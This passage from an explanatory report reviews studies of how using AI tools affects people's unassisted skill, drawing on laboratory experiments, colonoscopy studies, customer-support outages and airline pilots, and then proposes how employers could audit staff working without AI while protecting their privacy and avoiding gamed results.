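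The evidence for solo share is thin. The estimate's plausible range runs from 0.002 to 0.246, which barely excludes zero. When the researchers tested the model on people they had left out when fitting it, replacing the number of requests with solo share reduced the prediction error by only about 3 percent. People also decided for themselves when to ask, and someone who is baffled by a puzzle will probably ask early and learn little from it, with or without an AI.

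An employer could still record something similar at little cost. If the insurance office's software hid the tool's recommendation until a handler clicked to see it, the manager could check how long each handler had read the file before clicking.

### Good with the AI, poor without it

In one experiment, the people who did best with an AI tended to do worse than others once it was removed. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Participants finished a game that was already near its end, with help from a chat assistant that had access to the best next move. They then played two similar endgames alone.

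Among the 97 people who finished every round, the correlation between assisted and unassisted results was −0.31. When playing alone, 38 percent of the 29 people who did well with the assistant reached the median score, compared with 66 percent of the 68 who did badly with it.

A control group of another 100 people played all three endgames alone, and comparison with them showed no measurable harm from the assistant on average. This points to a different explanation for the apparent damage. While the assistant was available, it raised the average score from 21.5 discs to 27.3 out of 64. In the later rounds without it, the people who had lost the assistant averaged 0.25 discs more than the control group, with a plausible range from 0.6 fewer to 1.1 more.

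Scores with and without the assistant can be negatively correlated without anyone's skill changing, if weaker players rely more on the assistant. Suppose a weak player would finish with 24 discs alone and a stronger one with 34. The weak player asks the assistant for every move and finishes with 40. The stronger player trusts their own ideas, takes little advice and finishes with 32. The weak player then has the higher score with the assistant, despite having the lower score without it.

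Participants' messages fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that asking for answers leaves people with nothing to learn from. The more often participants asked for the next move, the better they did with the assistant (a correlation of 0.38) and the worse they did alone (−0.22). One participant, who asked where to play and then typed "now?" four times, narrowly won with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. This participant lost badly with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. They still described the assistant as unhelpful.

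People who explained their own thinking to the assistant in at least 40 percent of their messages also did better afterwards, beating the control group, which never had an assistant, by 1.8 discs per game. No group did reliably worse than the control group. If asking for moves had damaged people's play, we would expect those who asked most often to have done clearly worse.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out selection. Before the assistant appeared, they recorded only one unaided move, the player's confidence in it and a rating of the player's own skill. Adjusting for these measures made no difference, but this is a weak test because the measures barely predicted solo results even in the control group. The researchers also excluded people who already played well. In a wider group, some players might have been good both with and without the assistant, which would have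 made the correlation less negative.

The relationship is not always negative. In the study of mathematics, physics and moral questions described earlier, people who did better alone also tended to do better with the AI. A manager therefore cannot assume that the people who perform best with the AI are either the weakest or the strongest without it.

The manager also cannot rely on asking people to assess themselves. After playing alone, the people who had lost the Othello assistant rated their success higher than the control group did, although they had played no better. The Turkish students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guided one thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Among the BCG consultants, experience with ChatGPT increased their confidence that it could solve four problems it could not, such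 as finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, however, the AI users correctly reported learning less than the control group.

### Experiments that found no harm

Some experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. These students scored 0.25 SD higher than the rest on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.27 SD higher on a longer test about a week later.

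These students were free to have the AI write the essay, but only 16 percent of all those with access used it to draft text, while 44 percent used it to explain difficult concepts. They spent less time drafting than the control group and more time reading and looking for information. The test also asked about facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well, whereas debugging is harder to learn from an explanation.

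The immediate result is less certain because students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules more often during the test, so some of their advantage may have come from cheating.

The Argentine business experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also found no loss. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, used several sources of information to diagnose the problem and wrote a reply explaining it. With AI, less educated people scored 1.24 SD higher and more educated people 0.83 SD higher. On questions answered without AI immediately afterwards, less educated people who had used AI still scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. The advantage for more educated people was too small to distinguish from zero.

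Those questions were about the case people had just worked on, including the root cause of the problem, so someone could have done well by remembering the AI's diagnosis. A new case would have better tested whether they could diagnose a problem themselves. Still, AI users who relied heavily on the assistant did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard, whereas they did well on the main task regardless of effort.

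How people used AI may partly explain the mix of benefits and losses in these experiments. People usually learned more when they used it to understand something than when they used it to get an answer. But only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned different kinds of help, and its guided chatbot prevented the loss without producing a gain.

### Missing gains and lost skill

A low score without the AI can mean that people lost skill or only that they didn't gain any. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the same people could do before they had the AI, and few of these experiments measured that well.

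| Experiment | Result without the AI, compared with the control group | Earlier measure of the same skill | What the result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, unrestricted chatbot | Lower | None just before practice | Probably a missing gain |
| Mathematics, guided chatbot | About the same | None just before practice | No clear effect |
| Consultants | About the same | Only people's own ratings of their coding | No sign of learning |
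| New programming library | Lower | Nobody had used the library | A missing gain |
| Logic puzzles | Smaller improvement, weak evidence | Yes, and every group improved | Possibly a missing gain |
| Othello | About the same | One move and a self-rating | No clear effect |
| Essay topics | Higher | Yes, with different questions | A gain |

None of these experiments demonstrates deskilling. The programmers could not have lost knowledge of a library they had never used. The Turkish students had covered their topics before, so they could have lost skill, but the simplest explanation for their lower marks is that the control classes learned more from an hour of practice. The fraction experiments come closer, because adults learned fractions at school, but a few minutes without practice or some impatience could explain the lower scores.

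A missing gain in skill still matters, because an apprentice who learns less from every job may never become a competent supervisor, even though no test would ever show a decline. It is unclear whether small shortfalls add up. The Turkish students might have caught up when they revised for their next exam, or they might have fallen a little further behind each week. The experiment could not distinguish these possibilities because it tested students only at the end of each session.

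Most longer-term evidence comes from observing people who chose for themselves how to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of recorded interactions to follow students on a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that a chatbot could easily solve with those it could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that students now spend less time on the problems and learn less from them. The study covers a much longer period than any experiment, but other changes in how students study could have affected some kinds of problem more than others.

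*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) links the 2018–2025 online practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao concludes that the qualifying rounds seem to admit programmers who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. If so, we can learn little from the finalists' results about how AI affected everyone else. A company that audited only the staff it had already promoted would have the same problem.

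*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between short and long interventions. This is only weak evidence that harm doesn't build up with time, because a real difference may have gone undetected and because university students are still acquiring the skills in question.

Experienced staff differ from almost everyone in these experiments, including the programmers with seven years' experience, who were beginners at the task they were given. A lift technician who has diagnosed rare faults for fifteen years is very unlikely to forget how in 90 minutes, so a short session that found no loss would be poor evidence that the skill is safe. If the session did find a loss, the cause could be annoyance, impatience or a slow start after the tool was removed, any of which might pass by the next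 morning.

The experiments therefore help the lift company decide how its apprentices should use the tool more than they help it judge its four on-call technicians. The company could reasonably have apprentices attempt a diagnosis before they see the tool's suggestion. To judge the technicians, it would need evidence from people who, like the bowel specialists mentioned earlier, already had a skill, worked with an AI for months and then had to work without it.

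## What workplaces reveal when the AI is absent

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI tool in colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The doctors were already skilled at the procedure, and they continued to examine some patients without the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unassisted colonoscopies from before and after the tool was introduced.

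The tool marks possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. The most important of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Clinics judge a doctor by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off according to the date. The researchers reviewed records from about three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after it arrived to allow the doctors time to get used to it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

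| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tool | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, tool switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, tool switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 points, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10.5. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the examinations as independent when they came from only 19 doctors in four clinics. The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two thirds of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter, so these five may have had something else in common, such as the clinic they worked in.

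It is unclear whether patients came to harm. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six, so they may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths, though these numbers are small.

A clinic that compared only days with and without the tool would have credited it with raising detection by about three points. But detection with the tool was about three points lower than in the months before it arrived, although chance could explain either difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such tools if doctors in the comparison group had got worse through using the tool on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this depends on whether those doctors had used the tool at all.

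### Other explanations for the Polish result

The patients examined after the tool arrived included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was missing for 35 percent of patients before the tool arrived and 40 percent afterwards, which limited what the researchers could adjust for. Zhou thinks differences between the patients probably still distort the result somewhat.

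In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI professor Venet Osmani points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients with symptoms or earlier growths from their waiting lists. The 1,382 examinations exclude screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of these colonoscopies did. But the suspension could also have changed the mix of patients. The records do not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

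A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection whether the tool was on or off, and the detection rate with the tool was disappointing. Lost skill could have the same effect. The tool can only mark what the camera shows, so a doctor who inspects the bowel less thoroughly will miss growths with or without it. A clinic that never received the tool could have helped separate these explanations, as the second office did for the tax authority, but the study did not include one.

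Switching the tool on or off by date should have prevented doctors from choosing which patients to examine without it. But Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned this way. Staff who knew the schedule could in principle have booked certain patients on certain days.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started highest, by 12.1 points from 39.7 percent at one and by 8.4 points from 29.4 percent at the other. Regression could explain why the falls were so unequal, but it would explain the overall fall only if detection across the clinics as a group had been unusually high by chance that autumn.

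Even if the tool caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly think that people who rely on such a tool become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. The insurance handler who knew the flood exclusion but did not stop to think about it fits this explanation better than the one who had forgotten it.

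Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more benign interpretation. When a tool takes over the search for growths, doctors may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They call this *skill reallocation* and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need without the tool. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating, which seems right, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

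### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026, and Yuichi Mori worked on both it and the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

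| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and after its removal they still did better than they had at the start. But that second difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that neither group had gained or lost skill.

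The trial is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish study. The estimates for the experienced doctors are compatible with a true rate of about 23 percent after the tool's removal, a loss of five points. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest growths, so both studies could be right if those were what the Polish doctors had been missing. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the tool too little to lose skill because of it. It did not improve their results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

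The trial could not show whether the tool had held back the less experienced doctors. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve anyway, but there was no comparison group to show by how much. Earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees' detection rates level off fairly early, which makes it less likely that the tool prevented a large improvement.

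Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results may differ because of when the doctors were tested. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Any harm might therefore fade once people stop using the tool.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits that explanation poorly. One hospital centre installed an AI tool in half its examination rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. If alternating were enough to cause harm, the harm should have appeared there too. Yet detection without the tool did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. They could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the researchers urge caution in *Reply to Henry and East*. *Bridging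 the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. The lift company has good reason to check whether its on-call technicians are losing their skills, but it should not assume that they will.

### When the system goes down

An AI outage may give a company an unplanned audit of how well its employees work without the AI. Nobody chooses the cases or has a chance to prepare, and the customers are real, so people have the usual reasons to try.

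Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages in this way. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large American software firm, which gave different agents an AI assistant at different times. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 percent, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

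When the assistant unexpectedly stopped working, agents were still more productive than before they had it. The gains were largest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. In audit terms, part of the improvement on the targeted measure was real learning.

Ordinary experience could explain some of that improvement, but agents who did not yet have the assistant provide a comparison group. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The link between improvement and following suggestions is harder to interpret, because the agents who followed them most closely may also have been the keenest to learn.

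Productivity is also only part of good service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which customer-service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform received an AI assistant. The agents worked faster and received better ratings, but customer retrials, the experiment's objective measure of quality, did not improve. An agent who closes chats quickly during an AI outage might also be leaving customers' problems unsolved. The paper leaves lasting learning and deskilling to future work.

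The insurance office could also use outages if the manager recorded when they happened and had the senior colleague check the claims decided in those hours. Twelve handlers might decide 60 claims in half a day. If they got 78 percent right, chance alone could shift that figure by about ten points either way, so the manager would need several outages to learn much. As with randomly chosen claims, the manager should also count any that handlers put aside until the tool returns.

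### Teaching and replacing

The support agents apparently learned from their tool, while the Polish doctors may have become worse through using theirs. One possible reason is that agents can remember a suggested reply, such as a clear explanation of a billing problem, and use it later without help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats from before and after the tool was introduced and found signs that less skilled agents had begun to write more like the best ones.

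This may also explain why following the AI closely was associated with learning here, whereas people who asked for answers in the laboratory experiments tended to learn less. Customers ask the same questions repeatedly, so the same answers remain useful, while the solution to one fraction problem is of little use for the next.

When AI draws a box around a growth, it shows the doctor where to look in that image. Much of the skill lies in searching patiently when there may be nothing to find, and doctors have less reason to practise this when a tool searches for them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI. Still, a beginner might learn what subtle growths look like by seeing thousands of boxes, so the same tool could improve recognition while weakening search.

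When a tool takes over a task completely, workers may have nothing left to learn from. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to true deskilling than anything in the colonoscopy studies, where the Polish doctors still knew how to examine a bowel.

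The workers' experience probably matters too. A support agent in the second month has more skill to gain than to lose, while the reverse is true of a doctor with 28 years' experience. But the two studies also differed in their tools, tasks and measures, and one relied on scheduled days without AI while the other relied on breakdowns. The Norwegian trial gave the same tool to experienced and less experienced doctors and found no lasting change in either group, so experience alone does not determine the outcome.

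The support assistant was also much weaker than current AI. A newer one might handle a whole conversation while the agent only approved it, which would make the agent's job more like the accountants'. An employer can roughly gauge the risk by asking what someone could reuse from the tool's output on a day without it. An apprentice lift technician might learn much more from a suggested diagnosis that explains which faults it rules out and why than from a bare instruction to replace a part.

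### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for decades. An autopilot can move the controls, a *flight director* can show the pilot which way to steer, and a flight computer can follow the whole route. The pilots supervise and must take over when something fails.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All of them had learned to fly without an autopilot or flight director, but only two said they ever practised with both switched off. The researchers varied the amount of automation and counted how often the pilots strayed from their assigned course, height or speed.

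The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival and approach, they did not make significantly more errors without the autopilot, and those who had practised recently did no better than the rest. They had more trouble with a *missed approach*, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one hand-flown version, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots had more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer, they had to keep track of the plane's position and decide what to do next, using radio beacons that none of them had practised with recently. They missed five of 32 assigned heights, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they hand-flew a route the computer had worked out, their height errors during the arrival had averaged less than 1,000 feet. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture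 of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also planted faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the usual warnings, much as an auditor might seed errors. Pilots often struggled to recognise the faults.

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. If attention protects these skills, people might keep them by actively checking a machine's work, even if they seldom do it themselves. However, the study had only 16 pilots, and the less capable ones may simply have been more easily distracted.

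Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment could not measure how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, as had other cognitive skills. The pattern was the same as in the automation experiment, although stopping flying altogether is more drastic than using an autopilot.

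This suggests that the lift company should test how technicians reason about a fault before checking whether they can still use their tools. A technician who replaces parts every day may be out of practice at working out which part has failed.

### How recurrent checks work

Aviation rules limit how long pilots can go without flying, rather than relying on them to notice when they are out of practice. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. To fly by instruments alone, which demands more thought, they must have flown within the past six months.

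These rules require recent activity, but someone can be active without having recently practised a particular skill. The pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, yet none had recently practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer. Similarly, an employer who counts how many cases someone has handled with AI would not learn whether that person has recently practised handling them alone.

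Airlines therefore also test their pilots, usually once or twice a year. An examiner has them handle emergencies in a simulator, such as an engine failure during take-off, and pilots who fail must retrain before they carry passengers again. Airlines run the tests whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and the tests cover events too rare and dangerous to wait for.

A recurrent check, however, differs from an audit test in the sense used here because it has high stakes for the pilot. Pilots know roughly which emergencies to expect and have good reason to rehearse them. This helps if the airline mainly wants them to be ready for an engine failure, because rehearsing makes them ready. But a good result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a failure they had not rehearsed. Casner and colleagues came closer to an audit by using unannounced faults and an airport that most of the pilots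 had never flown to. The lift company might need to give its on-call technicians both a regular drill in freeing trapped passengers, which they are welcome to prepare for, and an occasional test on an unfamiliar fault, whose result has no consequences for them.

### Fears of losing skill

Scientific American reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health says that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

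These are signs of concern and do not show that anyone has lost a skill. People in the experiments described earlier often misjudged what they had learned. Respondents may also have been repeating what they had read, since the Polish study had received wide coverage by then. In some fields, people can report little more than expectations. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists in lung procedures about the risk they perceived, in a field where many of the AI tools are just emerging.

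Some of the skills people fear losing may also turn out not to matter. Tanner quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The technology improved in time, which nobody could have counted on at the start.

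An employer can still use a survey to decide what to audit first. The survey would be more useful if it asked staff what they have done without the tool in the past six months, as Casner and colleagues asked their pilots, as well as whether they feel rusty. Even then, the answers are only a guide, since the pilots flew well by hand with very little practice.

No employer appears to have published repeated tests of how staff who use AI perform without it. Some may run such tests privately, but the public evidence comes from researchers who studied clinics or made use of a company's outages. Even in medicine, such evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and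 without AI separately and regularly schedule work or simulation with the tool switched off.

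## Running the audit without turning it into another target

Suppose the insurance company starts paying branch managers a bonus when their handlers' accuracy without the tool improves in the audits, and keeps the vendor's contract only if that accuracy doesn't fall. In the first year, handlers get 72 percent of the audit claims right. A year later they get 80 percent, so the company pays the bonuses and renews the contract.

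By then the managers have noticed that flood exclusions and late notifications come up in every audit, and they have devoted their training sessions to these two topics. The vendor has added practice exercises that resemble the audit claims. If someone drew 100 fresh claims from the files, the handlers might get only 73 percent right. Seven of the eight points would then be inflation, and the company would need another audit to discover it, because Campbell's law applies to an audit once anyone gains from its result.

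Marking schemes can become targets too. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher who said about one scheme, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." A bonus for improvement also gives a branch a reason to do badly in its first audit, or to have its weakest handlers on holiday during the second.

Few people in an organisation have a reason to want an honest audit. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in American schools has the same incentive, to maximise score gains. Audit questions can only leave those gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Similarly, at the insurer, the manager who bought the tool wants it to have worked, the vendor wants to renew the contract, and the handlers want to look competent. The company's owners have more reason to want the truth, because they pay for the wrong decisions when the tool fails, but they seldom decide what a branch measures.

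### Leaving people little to prepare for

Reporting one average for the whole office removes most of the personal stakes, and it loses little because individual results are so unreliable anyway. But averages can reveal more than the employer intends. Suppose the manager learns that twelve handlers averaged 72 percent, then asks for the figure without one of them and learns that the other eleven averaged 73. The missing handler's result is easy to work out:

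(12 × 72) − (11 × 73) = 864 − 803 = 61 percent

The auditor should therefore release one figure per round and refuse requests for figures on smaller groups. Group reporting still leaves the manager under pressure, which may be passed on to the staff. If the company insists on rewarding managers, it could give substantial weight to things other than scores, such as an inspector's judgement, as Koretz and Béguin suggest for schools.

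Giving each handler a different sample of claims makes the audit harder to prepare for. If each of the twelve handlers decides a different set of 20 claims, the audit uses 240, and a handler who tells colleagues about all of theirs reveals only a twelfth of it. Nobody should compare the handlers' results, which won't be comparable anyway because some handlers will get harder claims.

A large employer can sample people as well. The tax authority could audit 25 of its 100 reviewers each quarter, which would take much less staff time. The quarterly average could easily be three or four points off, so the authority should combine several quarters before drawing conclusions. Koretz and Béguin warn that samples can change over time, by accident or on purpose. Someone outside the office should draw the names and report who was missing, since leaving out weak students may have inflated Texas's results.

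Changing the tasks prevents people from learning them, but if all of them change, nobody can tell whether a lower result means less skill or harder tasks. Koretz and Béguin consider a completely unpredictable exam impractical for this reason, and because it would need too many questions. A compromise is to reuse a minority of the tasks and compare results on the old and new ones. If handlers found both kinds equally hard at first and now get 80 percent of the old claims right but only 73 percent of the new ones, the old claims have probably leaked.

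When the insurer writes new claims, it should vary how they present the problem as well as the names and amounts, for example by putting the crucial fact in a builder's report instead of the customer's letter. Koretz and Béguin describe research by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless on questions from an American graduate admission test. Mathematics questions that shared both the content and the style of an earlier question were generally easier than those that shared only its content.

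Koretz and Béguin conclude that using audit questions will require either a change in policy or an independent third party with no stake in the gains. The airport screeners did worse when an outside contractor tested them, which shows why the choice of auditor matters. A vendor should not write or mark an audit of its own tool. An outside firm is better, but it may want to please whoever decides whether to rehire it, so the company's board should appoint it for several rounds in advance. A small office could trade audits with another branch, with the senior colleague at each branch choosing and marking the other's claims.

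### Tests that should have consequences

Keeping incompetent people away from dangerous work requires a test of individuals, such as a licensing exam, because an anonymous average cannot identify them. Such a test should have consequences, give everyone comparable tasks, include enough tasks for a reliable result and let people appeal. Examiners want candidates to prepare for it, as airlines want pilots to prepare for their recurrent checks.

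An audit can help with two limitations of a licensing exam. The exam shows what people can do after months of revision, but much less about how they will decide an ordinary claim three years later. Also, if the pass rate rises, the exam alone cannot show whether candidates know more or have only learned to pass the exam.

Using a hiring test as the baseline for later audits, perhaps to save money, would exaggerate any loss of skill, because applicants prepare and try hard to get the job, while employees have little reason to do either in a low-stakes audit. A handler who scored 80 percent when applying and 74 percent a year later may be just as skilled as before.

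Some employers now forbid AI in hiring tests. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that "through 2026" the loss of critical-thinking skills from using generative AI would push half of the world's organisations to require "AI-free" skills assessments. With less than a month of 2026 left, nobody appears to have published a count of how many do, so the forecast is poor evidence of what employers actually require.

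The indirect evidence is mixed. Testlify, which sells skills tests, reports in *The State of AI-Ready Talent 2026* (2026) that a third of organisations run no skills assessment at any point in hiring. If that is typical, hiring tests alone could make the forecast true only if three quarters of the remaining organisations required an AI-free test. Tilo (2026), in *Employers favour skills tests over resumes amid hiring 'confidence crisis'*, reports growing interest in skills tests, but these may well allow AI. The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026) describes a trend in the other direction, with candidates for non-technical jobs having to show how they would use AI tools. Gartner expected this too, predicting in the same announcement that by 2027 three quarters of hiring processes would test proficiency with AI. Both forecasts could come true, since an employer can set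 one task with AI and another without it.

If AI-free tests become common, it may be because employers want to catch applicants who exaggerate their skills, rather than because of the decline in critical thinking that Gartner cited. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, surveyed US workers in April 2026, and nearly three in five said they had worked with someone hired for skills they lacked. Applicants exaggerated long before chatbots, so the survey doesn't show that AI is to blame. But catching exaggeration is a good reason to test applicants without AI, whether or not critical thinking has declined. SHRM's Ashley Miller recommends on-site simulations or asking candidates to defend their past work aloud.

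A hiring test also comes too early to detect how the employer's own AI tool changes the way people work. Someone who passes the test without AI in January may have stopped reading policy schedules by December.

### From an audit result to a decision

Audit results should change the work, since the audit is otherwise a waste of time. They should not affect people's pay or jobs, because an audit that leads to dismissals becomes a target.

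Koretz and Béguin do not say how large a discrepancy should be before anyone acts on it, so employers need their own rule. This one is an untested proposal. Before the audit, the employer decides how large a fall in unassisted competence, relative to similar staff without the tool, it can tolerate. It also sets a minimum level for duties that people must be able to perform alone. It then looks at the whole 95 percent range, not just the best estimate.

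| Audit result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Any fall within the range is tolerable. | No action until the next audit |
| The range includes both tolerable and intolerable falls. | Audit more people or cases, and take only cheap precautions meanwhile |
| Every value in the range is an intolerable fall. | Regular practice without the AI |
| People do well alone but miss too many seeded errors. | Change the tool, for example by hiding its recommendation until the person has answered |
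| On a safety-critical duty, the range extends below the minimum. | Arrange backup or reassign the duty until people pass an individual check |

Suppose the tax authority can tolerate a fall of three points. The estimated loss is two points, but the range runs from a loss of 4.5 to a gain of 0.5, so the result is inconclusive and the authority should audit more reviewers. An hour of practice a month would be a reasonable precaution. It would not be reasonable to withdraw the tool, because accuracy on ordinary returns would drop from 82 to 71 percent to prevent a loss of about two points that may not exist.

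The lift company needs a stricter standard because a mistake could leave passengers trapped. It decides that on-call technicians must be able to solve at least 80 percent of simulated emergencies without the tool. The four technicians attempt ten each and solve 34 of the 40, or 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent, and differences between the technicians would widen it. Because their true rate could be below 80 percent, the company should keep its contract for emergency support.

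Showing that the technicians are above the minimum would take about 250 simulated emergencies at the same success rate, which is hardly practical for four people. A small company can therefore rarely prove that its staff can cope alone, and it should plan for backup even when the audit goes well. The tax authority, by contrast, can wait for evidence of harm before doing anything expensive.

Before ordering practice, the employer should check how many cases people skipped or rushed, because boredom needs a different remedy. It should also check that the practice works. The Boeing 747 pilots who had recently practised flying by hand did no better than the rest, so practice may do little if it covers the wrong skill. If several offices have poor results, the employer could start practice sessions in half of them, chosen at random. The worst offices will probably improve somewhat even without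 practice, through regression to the mean, and the employer can use the other half to measure that improvement.

Reassigning a duty affects particular people, so an anonymous audit should never be the only basis for it. The lift company should give the technicians a separate, announced check with known standards and a chance to retake it. If on-call work comes with an allowance, they should keep it while they retrain. Otherwise they will have a strong reason to find out next year's simulated faults in advance.

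### Notice, consent and privacy

Before an audit starts, staff should know what it measures, who will see the results, how long the auditor will keep them and which decisions could follow. Only details such as which claims contain seeded errors have to stay secret. Afterwards, the auditor can show staff the errors so that they learn from the audit.

Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that they agreed freely. But if refusing is easy, the people with the most to fear from the audit will refuse, and their absence will raise the average score, just as it would rise if weak reviewers left. If the weakest 20 of the tax authority's 100 reviewers declined, and they would have averaged 57 percent, the office's average would rise from 71 to 74.5 percent.

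One compromise is to treat a short, anonymous audit as an ordinary part of the job, agreed in advance with staff representatives, and to ask for individual consent to anything more intrusive, such as screen recording. The auditor should still report how many people declined and how accurate those people were on earlier work.

The auditor needs to match each person's results from one year to the next. It can label the results with code numbers, keep the list linking codes to names away from the manager, and delete that list when the comparison is finished. In the EU, results that the auditor can trace to a person remain personal data even under a code number, so data-protection law still applies. National law may also require the employer to consult workers' representatives.

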